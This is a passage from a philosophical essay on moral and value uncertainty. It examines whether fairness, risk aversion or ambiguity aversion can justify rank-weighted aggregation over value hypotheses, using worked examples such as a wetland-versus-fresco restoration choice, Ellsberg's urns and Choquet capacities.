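
Each policy has a value of 1 in two of the four combinations and 0 in the other two. All three policies give the foundation the same gamble over the true value.

Neither reason for the human ranking applies here. P1 was better than P2 because it prevented one person from ending up with less than another. But each combination in the new table contains a single true value, so no policy produces ex post inequality. P2 was better than P3 because it gave Bob a chance. P3 gives hypothesis 2 no chance of guiding the foundation's choice, but the foundation doesn't owe it one, because passing over a hypothesis doesn't harm it.

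The defence of paternalism fails too. A planner who chooses P2 or P3 for Ann and Bob knows that one of them will lose, but the foundation doesn't know whether it will have achieved anything.

Gini weights across the hypotheses still produce the scores in the previous table, since the arithmetic is the same. But ranking P1 above P3, for example, with these weights requires treating two identical gambles differently.

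### Harsanyi's premises for hypotheses

One can apply Harsanyi's theorem to hypotheses instead of people. The first premise requires each hypothesis to value a prospect at its expected score. The second requires the agent's overall ranking to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The third requires an option that is at least as good under every hypothesis to be at least as good overall. Together they again imply that the overall ranking follows a weighted sum of the hypotheses' scores, which rules out weights that fall with rank.

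Egalitarians' two reasons for resisting that conclusion about people do not apply to hypotheses. Diamond rejected the second premise because people are entitled to a chance, and ex post egalitarians reject the third because a prospect that is good for everyone can be certain to produce a loser. Suppose the coin decides which hypothesis gives which score, both for the policy with amounts of 9 and 81 and for the one with amounts of 25 and 64. The first policy has the higher expected score under each hypothesis, 45 against 44.5. Among people, it was certain to leave one person at 9 and another at 81, but only one hypothesis is true, so the true value will be either 9 or 81. An agent might still prefer the second policy because its possible values are closer together, but that preference would reflect caution about risk rather than concern for a loser.

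Mongin and Pivato discuss another doubt about ex ante Pareto that also doesn't apply to value hypotheses. People sometimes agree on a plan only because they disagree about the facts, as when each expects the state in which she would gain. Philippe Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. If people's probabilities differ as well as their utilities, Harsanyi's premises can contradict one another. Value hypotheses don't assign probabilities to coin flips or shocks, so the agent can use its own probabilities throughout.

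This makes Harsanyi's argument stronger for hypotheses than for people, but still not conclusive. An agent could reject the second premise because it thinks rationality permits caution about value, just as Buchak thinks it permits caution about ordinary gambles. The first premise could also fail, because a hypothesis could assign a prospect a value other than its expected score. Even if both premises hold, the theorem shows only that each hypothesis gets some positive weight, which may reflect the agent's credence, the size of the hypothesis's units or both. To identify the weights with credences, the agent needs the common scale that expected value always requires.

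### What a preference for the coin requires

Someone might accept all this and still want the foundation to toss a coin instead of simply restoring the wetland. A result from Bradley and Stefánsson helps identify what else this person must believe. In the case of people, they compare two amounts. The first is the level that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as giving the good to one person outright. The second is the sure amount that would be just as good for each person as an even chance of the good. If everyone has the same attitude to risk and ex ante Pareto holds, the lottery is better exactly when the first amount is smaller than the second, which means that society must be more averse to inequality than individuals are to risk.

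For the foundation, the first number is the sure value, the same under both hypotheses, that would be as good as 1 under one and 0 under the other. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, it is 0.25. The second number is the sure value that would be as good as tossing the coin for 1 or 0. If the foundation simply averages over the coin's results, this number is 0.5, and the foundation prefers the toss. But if it is equally cautious about coins, and squares cumulative probabilities for both the hypotheses and the coin, the second number is also 0.25. The preference then disappears, because the risk-weighted rule gives all three policies a score of 0.25. General caution about value therefore can't explain a preference for the coin. To prefer it, the foundation would have to be more cautious about a probability of 1/2 that a hypothesis is true than about a probability of 1/2 that a coin lands heads.

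There might be a reason for that if the credence of 1/2 were only a guess, but here it is as well founded as the coin's odds. Another possible reason is that everyone can see how the coin lands, whereas the foundation may never learn whether wild nature or art has value. That would favour P1, whose value is known as soon as the coin lands, but it would not favour P2 over P3, since after either the foundation still doesn't know whether it restored the right thing.

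Suppose tossing the coin delays the work, so that under P2 whichever project the foundation carries out achieves only 0.6 instead of 1 if it is the valuable one. Under the ex ante rule, this version of P2 scores 0.3, which still beats the 0.25 for P3. Yet the foundation has exchanged an even chance of achieving 1 for an even chance of achieving 0.6, with nothing otherwise. When the coin is between patients, a hospital might accept some loss of benefit in order to treat Bob fairly. The foundation has no one in Bob's position, so it would lose benefit without treating anyone more fairly.

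Suppose the foundation tosses the coin and it comes up for the fresco. The foundation's credences haven't changed, and it is about to act on one hypothesis outright, which it wanted to avoid. If a toss was better than acting outright before, another toss should be better now, and so on without end. Critics have raised the same problem for ex ante egalitarians. The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who defend an ex ante egalitarian rule, reply that later decisions may depend on the past, so one toss is enough. Their reply is convincing for patients, because once Bob has lost a fair toss, he can't complain that he had no chance. But it gives the foundation no reason to stop, because the first toss didn't satisfy anybody's claim.

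### Valuing the chance itself

So far, each hypothesis has scored only what the foundation finally achieves, but a hypothesis could also attach value to chances. Bradley and Stefánsson defend a theory of this kind for people, on which a chance of a good is itself good for a person, whether or not she cares about it, and each increase in that chance is worth less the higher the chance already is. A half chance for each of two patients is then better overall than certainty for one, so even a utilitarian would toss a coin to decide between them.

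Suppose that under each of the foundation's hypotheses, an even chance of restoring the right thing is worth 0.7. P1 and P2 are then worth 0.7 under both hypotheses, while P3 is still worth 1 under one and 0 under the other. The expected values are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, so the foundation should prefer P2 to P3 even without giving extra weight to low scores. This doesn't reproduce the whole human ranking, because P1 and P2 remain equal. The preference for P2 over P3 also depends on how much an even chance is worth. If it were worth only 0.25 under each hypothesis, as it would be if the value of a chance were the square of its probability, P3 would be the best policy.

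Dietrich and Jabarian show that the advice to maximise expected value is ambiguous when an agent is unsure about both facts and values, as here. Under Ex-Ante Expectationalism, each hypothesis evaluates the whole prospect, coin included, and the agent averages these values. Under Ex-Post Expectationalism, each hypothesis evaluates only final results, and the agent averages over the coin and the hypotheses together. As they explain in an earlier paper, *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* (2019), the versions differ in how much uncertainty they include in what each hypothesis evaluates. Here, P2 has a value of 0.7 under the ex-ante version and 0.5 under the ex-post version. The two versions agree if each hypothesis values an even chance of success at half the value of success.

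Whether 0.7 is believable depends on what the hypothesis is about. A patient who loses a fair coin toss has at least had her claim taken seriously. It is much harder to believe that an unrestored wetland is better off, or that the world is better, because a coin toss could have led to the wetland's restoration.

An agent can also be unsure whether Diamond was right that chances matter. Suppose that under one hypothesis a half chance of the kidney is worth 0.7 to each patient, so tossing the coin is worth 1.4, while giving Ann the kidney is worth 1. Under the other hypothesis only the kidney matters, and both procedures are worth 1. The toss is better under the first hypothesis and equally good under the second, so an agent with any credence in the first should toss the coin if doing so has no downside. If the toss has a downside worth 0.1, the agent should still toss the coin as long as its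 credence in the first hypothesis is above 1/4. The first hypothesis already includes fairness to Ann and Bob in its scores, and the agent doesn't also have to be fair to the two hypotheses.

### Many choices instead of one

Coin tosses between hypotheses are also appealing when a choice recurs, because they make the total value much less risky. Suppose the foundation faces a hundred choices between restoring a wetland and restoring a fresco, and each hypothesis again values only final results. If the foundation always restores the wetland, the total true value will be either 100 or 0. If it tosses a coin each time, the total will probably be close to 50 whichever hypothesis is true, with a standard deviation of 5. The expected total is 50 in both cases.

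That difference affects what might happen, unlike any difference between P2 and P3. It matters to a foundation that would rather have a total near 50 than an even chance of 100 or nothing. But such a foundation doesn't need the coin, because it could alternate between wetlands and frescoes and achieve exactly 50 whichever hypothesis is true.

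## Risk aversion about which hypothesis is true

A foundation that prefers a certain 50 units of good to an even chance of 100 or nothing is being cautious about how much good it does, rather than fair to anyone. This caution doesn't depend on anyone having a claim, so it might support rank weights over hypotheses even though fairness does not.

### Why caution might be rational

An agent's utilities represent how good each outcome is, and its probabilities represent how likely each is. Neither determines how much a good result in one case makes up for a bad result in another. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, treats this as a third element of an agent's attitudes, represented by the function r in the risk-weighted rule. Averaging corresponds to one possible r, and Buchak sees no special reason to prefer it to the others.

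Buchak offers two interpretations of r. It can measure distributive justice among a person's possible future selves, or how someone trades off prudence (guarding against the worst possibilities) against venturesomeness (pursuing the best). Only the second interpretation is much use for value hypotheses. In the earlier wetland example, no possible self is worse off under one hypothesis than under another, but an agent can still be prudent about whether preserving the wetland achieves anything.

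This defence permits caution, within limits, but does not require it. Two foundations could agree on every credence and score and still rank A and B differently without either being mistaken. But someone who never drives for fear of an accident may have coherent preferences, and Buchak still considers her unreasonable because she gives too little importance to everything except the worst case. An agent that uses maximin over hypotheses is open to the same criticism, since one bad score under a hypothesis it barely believes will make it reject a very promising option.

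### The choice behind the veil of ignorance

Buchak also uses caution to derive rank weights among people. She starts from Harsanyi's impartial observer, who doesn't know which member of society they will be, a condition Rawls called the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi gave the observer an equal probability of being each member, whereas Rawls allowed no probabilities. Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal probabilities and his assumption that everyone's utilities share a scale, but replaces expected utility with the risk-weighted rule.

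Since many values of r are reasonable, different observers might rank societies differently. Buchak settles this with a principle about choosing for others. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would slightly ease a pulled muscle but do nothing for a spasm. A person could reasonably choose either for herself, but Buchak thinks she should give the acquaintance ice unless she knows he would take the risk. Under the more general Risk Principle, anyone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should choose as if that person had the most cautious reasonable attitude. Every observer who follows the principle gives the same extra weight to the worse positions in society, and Buchak concludes that social policy should give that weight to the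 people in them.

An agent facing several value hypotheses is in a similar situation to the observer, because only one of the possible positions will turn out to be its own. Buchak has to explain why caution about a single life should govern a society in which people occupy all the positions. The agent doesn't need this explanation, because choosing A will have only one result, worth 9, 6 or 0. So if caution is rational for the observer, it is rational for the agent.

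The Risk Principle is harder to transfer because it protects people from risks they might not have taken, and nobody bears the risk that the wetland is worthless. The agent doesn't have to guess anyone's attitude to risk, so the principle can't turn permissible caution into a duty.

Even if caution justifies rank weights over hypotheses, they needn't be as steep as the weights that seem right for people. Buchak cites a study by Eric Nord in which people judging health policies gave the worst-off about five times as much weight as the best-off. Most of them were much less cautious about risks to themselves. Buchak thinks this is because social weights reflect the most cautious reasonable attitude, whereas individuals may choose any reasonable attitude for their own lives. An agent that copied its weights over hypotheses from its views about fair distribution would probably be too cautious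 by its own standards.

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that the observer in Buchak's derivation can't have the probabilities the derivation requires. To compare principles of justice, the observer would have to know how many people would end up in each social class under each principle, which depends on details such as how much leisure people would give up for a given wage. This objection also matters for hypotheses, because the risk-weighted rule requires a credence in each one. Buchak's equal probabilities can't supply those credences, because they are meant to treat people as equals, and hypotheses aren't entitled to equal credence. If the agent has no usable credences, any reason it has for caution must be a form of ambiguity aversion.

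In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel (2020) points out that the observer may be uncertain about both who they are and what will happen. If they first discount each person's prospects to account for risk, and then give extra weight to whoever has the worst prospects, they seem to apply their risk aversion twice. Nebel thinks they would treat each combination of person and event as one possibility and apply the weights once.

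The same problem arises for an agent that is unsure about both facts and values. Suppose an option is worth 4 unless hypothesis 2 is true and a fair coin lands tails, in which case it is worth 0. If the agent has a credence of 1/2 in each of two hypotheses, the option's expected value is 3. An agent that applies r(p) = p² once, to the overall 3/4 chance of getting 4, scores the option at 2.25. If it applies the function first to the coin and then to the hypotheses, it scores the option at 1.75.

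### Four kinds of expected value

Dietrich and Jabarian find two differences between Harsanyi's impartial observer and an agent that is uncertain about value. First, the agent's credences in hypotheses need not be equal, while the observer's probabilities are. Second, the observer averages utilities derived from people's rankings of gambles, and Dietrich and Jabarian share Sen's doubt that these utilities measure value. An agent that averages value instead must still decide which uncertainties to include in the gambles it evaluates under each hypothesis.

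They illustrate this with an agent that has a credence of 1/2 in each of two hypotheses. Option 1 has a known result, worth 4 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other. Option 2 has two equally likely results, one worth 4 under both hypotheses and the other worth 0 under both. Both hypotheses are risk-averse. Under each, an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth 1 instead of its expected value of 2, as it is under the risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p².

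| Version of expected value | Uncertainty included in the gamble | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Facts | 2 | 1 |
| Ex-Post | None | 2 | 2 |
| Ex-Ante | Facts and hypotheses | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | Hypotheses | 1 | 2 |

Under Standard Expectationalism, the agent finds the value of each option under each hypothesis and averages the results. Option 1 gets 4 and 0, which average 2. Option 2 gets 1 under both, because both hypotheses penalise its factual risk. Under Ex-Ante Expectationalism, the agent works out its overall chance of each amount of value, counting its uncertainty about the hypotheses as well as the facts. Either option gives an even chance of 4 or 0. The agent then values that gamble under each hypothesis and gets 1 both times.

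Ex-Post Expectationalism averages the values of final results, so it never penalises risk. Reverse Expectationalism treats uncertainty about the value of each possible result as a separate gamble, so it penalises only option 1. In this classification, the standard version scores the foundation's coin toss separately under each hypothesis and then averages the scores. The "Ex-Ante" version also includes uncertainty about the hypotheses.

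Dietrich and Jabarian note that most work on moral uncertainty assumes the standard version. Under this version, the agent is risk-averse about facts whenever the hypotheses are, but never about which hypothesis is true.

### Taking the attitude to risk from the hypotheses

Alternatively, the agent could take its attitude to all risk about value from the hypotheses it finds credible. Dietrich and Jabarian call this risk-impartiality. Under this principle, an agent that is certain the true hypothesis is risk-averse should have a risk-averse overall ranking. They don't defend the principle at length, but it would give the agent a reason to have one attitude rather than another, which Buchak's defence doesn't.

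It can also produce rank weights. Option A again has scores of 9, 6 and 0, with a credence of 1/3 in each hypothesis. If all three hypotheses value gambles by the risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p², the Ex-Ante version gives A a score of 3, and B wins with 4. If all three are neutral about risk, A scores 5 and wins. When the hypotheses differ about risk, A's score is 5 − 2c, where c is the total credence in the risk-averse ones. The agent should therefore choose B only if c is above 1/2. This means the agent can have evidence about how cautious to be.

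The hypotheses must be averse to risk about value itself. Most people would prefer an enormous fortune to an even chance of twice as much or nothing, but perhaps only because the second fortune would improve their lives so little. Likewise, a hypothesis on which each further hectare of wetland matters less than the one before already includes that diminishing value in its scores, and gives no reason for rank weights. Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all the versions agree exactly when the agent is certain that an option's value is the average value of its possible outcomes. Under the Ex-Ante version, such an agent would have no reason to use rank weights.

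A critic can also accept that a hypothesis is risk-averse but deny that this implies anything about gambling on whether it is true. A hypothesis might imply that staking lives on a coin toss is wrong and have no implications for an agent who doubts the hypothesis. Dietrich and Jabarian assume that, under any given hypothesis, options with the same probabilities of the same amounts of value are equally good. The critic rejects their next step, which is to apply that valuation to gambles whose probabilities come partly from the agent's credences.

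The Ex-Ante version has a more serious problem, which we can show by taking some of Nebel's numbers for two people and applying them to two hypotheses. Suppose the agent has a credence of 1/2 in each hypothesis, and a fair coin also affects the results.

| Option | Hypothesis 1, heads | Hypothesis 1, tails | Hypothesis 2, heads | Hypothesis 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 24 | 56 | 32 | 32 |
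| F | 52 | 24 | 24 | 52 |

Suppose both hypotheses imply the risk function r(p) = p². Under hypothesis 1, E is an even chance of 24 or 56, which is worth 32. Under hypothesis 2, E is worth 32 for certain. F is an even chance of 24 or 52 under both, which is worth 31. E is therefore better whichever hypothesis is true. But when the agent combines the coin and the hypotheses into one gamble, E scores 30 and F scores 31. The agent then chooses F, despite being certain that F is worse under the true hypothesis. This is hard to accept from a rule that is supposed to follow the risk attitude that each hypothesis specifies.

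The agent could instead score each option under each hypothesis first and then apply rank weights to those scores. It would choose E, by 32 to 31, but this is the two-stage procedure that can count caution twice. Neither problem arises for A and B, because they involve no uncertainty about the facts. An agent that is uncertain about both facts and hypotheses, and wants to be cautious about both, must accept one of these problems.

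### Small credences and very high stakes

Caution about which hypothesis is true is most attractive when an act might be a moral catastrophe. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao quotes the philosopher Chelsea Rosenthal, who compares an act that might be either excellent or horrific with one that might be mildly good or mildly bad. The two could have the same expected value, but Rosenthal thinks the first may be reckless and the second acceptable.

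Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that caution would also prevent fanaticism, in which an unlikely theory with enormous stakes dictates what the agent does. In Baker's example, an agent has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one. The first option scores 10 under the moderate theory and 5 under the fanatical one, while the second scores 5 and 1,000,000. Their expected values are about 10 and 15, so an agent that maximises expected value follows the theory it thinks is almost certainly false.

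With r(p) = p², the second option's score falls to just over 5 and the first wins. But this works only because the stakes are no higher than a million. If the fanatical theory gave the second option more than about 50 billion, it would win again. Baker presents a dilemma for the risk-weighted rule. Large enough stakes will always overcome r unless it reduces small probabilities to zero. But if it does, the agent ignores those probabilities even when it shouldn't, and may treat a gamble that almost certainly yields a penny but carries a tiny chance of doom as a sure gain. Baker also cites philosophers who argue that such discounting leads to violations of dominance or to circular preferences.

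Risk aversion makes fanaticism worse when the unlikely theory gives an option a very low value. Suppose an agent must choose between 5 for certain and an option that scores 10 under the moderate theory but is catastrophic under the fanatical one. An agent that maximises expected value rejects the second option if the catastrophe scores below about −500,000. A risk-averse agent with r(p) = p² gives the worst case a weight of almost twice its credence, so it rejects the option at about −250,000. Baker notes that avoiding fanaticism about negative stakes would require risk seeking.

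Baker gives more attention to another kind of caution, in which the agent passes every score through a function with an upper limit and averages the results. A limit of 100 solves the original example but also hides differences that seem to matter. If one theory has 100,000 at stake and another has 10,000, both count as about 100, and the agent follows the second theory once its credence in that theory reaches 0.51.

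Baker adds that an agent that takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether caution is appropriate. This is a problem even for the Ex-Ante version, which averages over attitudes to risk. Suppose the agent is 99% confident in the cautious function r(p) = p² and 1% confident in risk neutrality. A favourable hypothesis with a credence of one in 100,000 then gets a weight of about one in ten million, whereas full confidence in caution would give it one in ten billion. The 1% doubt about caution therefore increases the fanatical hypothesis's influence about a thousandfold.

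Ittay Nissan-Rozen's *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) raises a more basic objection. It gives a counterexample to maximising expected moral value and to a wider family of rules, and attributes the failure to the assumption that amounts of moral value can be compared between theories. If that is right, caution can't justify rank weights, because they require these comparisons too.

### Whether the risks average out

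Zhao argues that even cautious agents should usually maximise expected value. Suppose 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has an even chance of saving all of them or none, and another is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the safe response. But if officials faced a hundred such choices with independent results, always taking the risk would have less than a 3% chance of saving fewer people overall.

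The reason is that the expected total grows in proportion to the number of choices, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Zhao extends this to series of different choices, as long as no single choice has stakes that far outweigh the rest. In a long enough series, anyone who isn't extraordinarily cautious will prefer the plan of always maximising expected value. An exception would be someone who would rather lose $5 than face a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10.

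Zhao appeals to resolute choice, the view that an agent should adopt the best long-term plan and keep to it, to show that this matters for a single choice. Without such a commitment, a person could prefer the risky plan for her life as a whole but make the safe choice every time. Zhao concedes that someone near the end of her life, with few choices left, might have reason to make the safe choice.

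Zhao sets moral uncertainty aside and notes that the argument can't be extended to it because, as Lloyd said in discussing luck, the same moral theory is true on every occasion. This is like settling all hundred bets with a single coin toss.

An agent with r(p) = p² would choose B over A if it faced the choice only once. Suppose it faces the choice a hundred times, and each time an independent matter of fact determines whether A is worth 9, 6 or 0. Always choosing A then has a risk-weighted score of about 479, against 400 for always choosing B. But if the value of A depends on which hypothesis is true, always choosing A is worth 900, 600 or 0 in total. Its risk-weighted score is 300, so B is better by the same proportion as in a single choice. Zhao also applies the argument to everyone's choices together, but adding more people doesn't change this result, because the same hypothesis is true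 for all of them.

An agent with a single attitude to risk can therefore have reason to act more cautiously about hypotheses than about facts. The difference comes from how the risks combine over many choices, so it gives no reason to treat a hypothesis differently from a coin toss in a single choice.

The risks can still offset one another if different options are bad under different hypotheses, as they did when the foundation alternated between wetlands and frescoes. Suppose an agent makes three choices, each between a risky option and an option worth 4 under every hypothesis.

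| Choice | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First risky option | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Second risky option | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Third risky option | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Total from the risky options | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total from the safe options | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Each risky option has a risk-weighted score of 3 on its own, so an agent that applies the weights to one choice at a time always takes the safe option. It ends up with 12, when it could have had 15 whichever hypothesis was true. This is a strong reason to apply the weights to the total value of a plan, which requires the agent to consider its choices together and keep to the plan it prefers.

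How much caution matters over many decisions depends on whether the same kind of option is bad under the same hypothesis each time. An agent that decides on a hundred dams, each good for a town but terrible if fish have moral standing, can't offset the risk of one dam with another. If fish do have moral standing, it will have been wrong about every dam it built.

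## Whether rank weights are only ambiguity aversion

A risk-averse agent deciding on a hundred dams needs a credence that fish have moral standing, and the risk-weighted rule treats that number as being as reliable as the odds of a coin toss. Few people could defend such a credence against someone who proposed half of it, or double. An agent might therefore be cautious because it distrusts its credences, even if it does not dislike gambles with known odds. This motive is closely connected to rank weights, which ignore credences altogether. Economists arrived at the same formula by modelling people who have no reliable credences.

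### Ellsberg's urns

The classic examples come from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes one with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person first chooses between winning $100 if the ball drawn is red and winning $100 if it is black. She then chooses between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow.

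Most people choose red the first time, and black or yellow the second time. No assignment of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black, but the second implies the reverse, because adding yellow to both bets should make no difference. The usual explanation is that people prefer chances they know. The chance of red is exactly 1/3 and the chance of black or yellow is exactly 2/3, whereas the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

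In Ellsberg's other example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg 1961) suggests that many people in such situations act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates imply, though they don't expect the worst. Rank weights have a similar effect because they give the lowest score more than an equal share of the weight.

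Experimenters have found the same preference among students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives, but it isn't universal. Ellsberg also imagined urns with ten colours and a bet that wins on only one of them. He expected a significant number of people to prefer the urn with unknown proportions, because the chance of winning there might be much better than one in ten. Several later experiments found a similar attraction to unknown odds when people had only a small chance of avoiding a loss. An agent that copied human attitudes would therefore sometimes favour an option because it scored well under an unlikely hypothesis.

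### From urns to rank weights

Schmeidler (1989) proposed a model of such choices in which probabilities need not add up. The model replaces the agent's probability function with a capacity v, which assigns a number to every set of possibilities. The empty set gets 0, the full set gets 1, and enlarging a set never lowers its number. For the 90-ball urn, the agent might give red 1/3, black and yellow 1/6 each, and "black or yellow" 2/3. The last number is larger than 1/6 + 1/6 because the agent knows how many balls are black or yellow in total but not how many are of each color.

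To score an option, one might multiply each result by the capacity of getting it and add up the products. Machina and Siniscalchi show why this fails. If each of three states has a capacity of 1/2, results of 7, 8 and 9 would score 12, while a guaranteed 10 would score only 10. Schmeidler instead used a method named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, which starts from the worst result and adds each possible improvement:

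s₁ + v(at least s₂)(s₂ − s₁) + … + v(at least sₙ)(sₙ − sₙ₋₁)

This has the same form as Buchak's rule, except that the capacity of each set replaces r applied to a credence. With the numbers above and a prize worth 1, a bet on red scores 1/3, a bet on black scores 1/6, and a bet on black or yellow scores 2/3. If "red or yellow" has a capacity of 1/2, the model reproduces both of the usual choices.

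In the same year, Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler published a model that keeps ordinary probabilities. The agent has too little information to settle on one prior, so it considers a set of priors and scores each option by its lowest expected value across the set. In the 90-ball urn, every prior gives red a probability of 1/3, while the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red therefore scores 1/3 and a bet on black scores 0, while a bet on red or yellow scores 1/3 and a bet on black or yellow scores 2/3.

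The two models agree when the capacity is convex, meaning that adding a possibility to a set raises its capacity at least as much as adding it to a smaller set inside that one. The Choquet score then equals the lowest expected value over all priors that give every set a probability at least as high as its capacity. Economists call these priors the core.

Rank weights are a special case. Marichal, in *Behavioral Analysis of Aggregation in Multicriteria Decision Aid*, credits Michel Grabisch with the result that OWA scores are exactly the Choquet scores whose capacity depends only on the number of items in a set. Kalina, in *Continuous OWA Operators*, cites the same equivalence. For value hypotheses, the capacity of any set of k hypotheses is the sum of the weights on the k best positions:

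v(any k hypotheses) = wₙ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + wₙ

The Gini weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 therefore give a capacity of 1/9 to any single hypothesis, 4/9 to any pair and 1 to all three. Option A, with its scores of 9, 6 and 0, is worth at least 6 under two hypotheses and 3 more under one of them. Its Choquet score is:

0 + (6 × 4/9) + (3 × 1/9) = 3

Adding a hypothesis to a set raises the set's capacity by the weight of the next position down. If the weights fall from worst to best, each increase is larger than the one before, so the capacity is convex. The OWA score is therefore also a worst case over a set of priors. For three hypotheses, we can find this worst case by assigning the three Gini weights to the hypotheses in every possible order, treating each assignment as a prior, and taking the lowest expected value.

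| Probability of hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Expected value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 7 |
| 5/9 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5.67 |
| 3/9 | 5/9 | 1/9 | 6.33 |
| 3/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 3.67 |
| 1/9 | 5/9 | 3/9 | 4.33 |
| 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | 3 |

The lowest expected value is 3, the OWA score. The two are always equal. If an order gives a higher score more probability than a lower one, swapping those two probabilities reduces the expected value by the difference between the probabilities times the difference between the scores. When no such swap remains, the lowest score has the largest probability, the next lowest has the second largest, and so on, which is how OWA assigns its weights. Mixtures of the six priors have expected values between 3 and 7, so including them doesn't change the minimum.

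Across the set, the probability of each hypothesis ranges from 1/9 to 5/9. Machina and Siniscalchi discuss the same preferences but state only the lower limit. The upper limit is also needed. Without it, the set would include a prior of 7/9 for hypothesis 3 and 1/9 for each of the others, which would reduce A's expected value to 1.67. Milder weights of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9 correspond to probabilities between 2/9 and 4/9. Maximin corresponds to allowing every probability from 0 to 1.

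### One formula with several motives

An agent with rank weights need not be averse to ambiguity. The Gini weights also follow from Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² for an agent that has a credence of 1/3 in each hypothesis and no doubts about those credences. This agent gives every option the same score as an ambiguity-averse agent with Gini weights, so their choices among options like A and B can't show which of them is averse to ambiguity.

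Economists have met this problem when trying to define ambiguity aversion. Machina and Siniscalchi imagine someone whose preferences fit both descriptions betting on which of three cities in an unfamiliar country is warmest in May. *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion* (Epstein 1999) counts people as neutral about ambiguity if their choices fit a single assignment of probabilities, however cautious they are about risk, so the bettor is neutral by its definition. Paolo Ghirardato and Massimo Marinacci instead compare people with expected-utility maximisers, and by their definition the bettor is averse to ambiguity. Machina and Siniscalchi don't think the example settles which definition is right.

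Epstein also shows that an agent with a convex capacity can like ambiguity. Suppose the agent's capacity is 1/12 for red, 1/6 each for black and yellow, 1/3 for black or yellow, and 1/2 for each of the other two pairs. This capacity is convex, but the agent prefers betting on black to betting on red, and prefers betting on red or yellow to betting on black or yellow, which is the reverse of the usual choices.

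Rank weights can't produce the usual choices either. If we apply the Gini weights to the three colours, every bet on one colour scores 1/9 and every bet on two colours scores 4/9. The agent is indifferent in both of Ellsberg's choices because its set of priors treats all three colours alike, even though it knows the number of red balls and not the number of black ones. An agent that is averse to ambiguity has to track where its information is good or poor, and a fixed list of rank weights can't represent that.

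People may also choose cautiously for more than one reason. In *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, Dean and Ortoleva combine caution about known and unknown probabilities in one model. They cite their own experiments, in which people who departed from expected utility with known probabilities were significantly more likely to make Ellsberg's choices. In their model, an agent that distorts known probabilities more than unknown ones can want to hedge, by combining options that do badly in different circumstances, without making Ellsberg's choices.

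### Making the chances known

We can separate the motives by changing the agent's situation in ways that matter to one motive but not to another. Suppose an engineer writes three reward functions for a robot and, after the robot acts, will roll a fair die to decide which one counts. The robot knows this. Option A scores 9, 6 and 0 under the three functions, and option B scores 4 under each.

The chance of each function is now exactly 1/3, so the set of priors has only one member. A robot that is averse only to ambiguity scores A at 5 and chooses it. A risk-averse robot with r(p) = p² still scores A at 3 and chooses B, because A is still a gamble. If fairness to the functions justified the Gini weights before the engineer announced the die roll, it would still justify them afterward, so a robot motivated by fairness would also still score A at 3.

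A person who hesitates over A can ask herself the same question. If she would take A once she trusted the figure of 1/3, her hesitation was about the credences. Real value hypotheses rarely come with known chances, but she can imagine a die and work out what she would choose.

### Learning which hypothesis is likelier

Now suppose the agent starts with the 1/9 to 5/9 set of priors and finds evidence that is 100 times likelier if hypothesis 1 is true than if either of the others is. An agent with a set of priors can update each one by Bayes' rule. The prior least favourable to A gave the hypotheses 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. After the evidence, these are in the proportions 100 to 3 to 5, and A's expected value is:

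(100 × 9 + 3 × 6 + 5 × 0) / 108 = 8.5

No other updated prior gives A a lower value. The agent therefore prefers A to B by a wide margin, even though it still judges A by its worst case. A risk-averse agent that began with credences of 1/3 responds in much the same way. It now has a credence of about 0.98 in hypothesis 1 and gives A a risk-weighted score of about 8.77.

Fixed rank weights still give A a score of 3, because they don't depend on credences. Someone who believes in fairness between hypotheses could make each hypothesis's claim proportional to its credence, as the bargaining models do, but that would be a different rule.

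### Tossing a coin when credences are unknown

Ambiguity aversion can also give an agent a reason to randomise. Suppose there are two hypotheses, and the agent's priors for the first range from 1/4 to 3/4. One option is worth 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, and another option has these values reversed. Each has a worst-case expected value of 1/4. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected value of 1/2 under either hypothesis, and so 1/2 whatever the prior.

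Howard Raiffa made this point in 1961 as an objection to Ellsberg. Someone who prefers red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow, should presumably prefer a coin toss between the two bets she prefers to a coin toss between the two she rejected. But whatever colour is drawn, each coin toss gives her an even chance of $100. Raiffa concluded that these judgments can't all be right.

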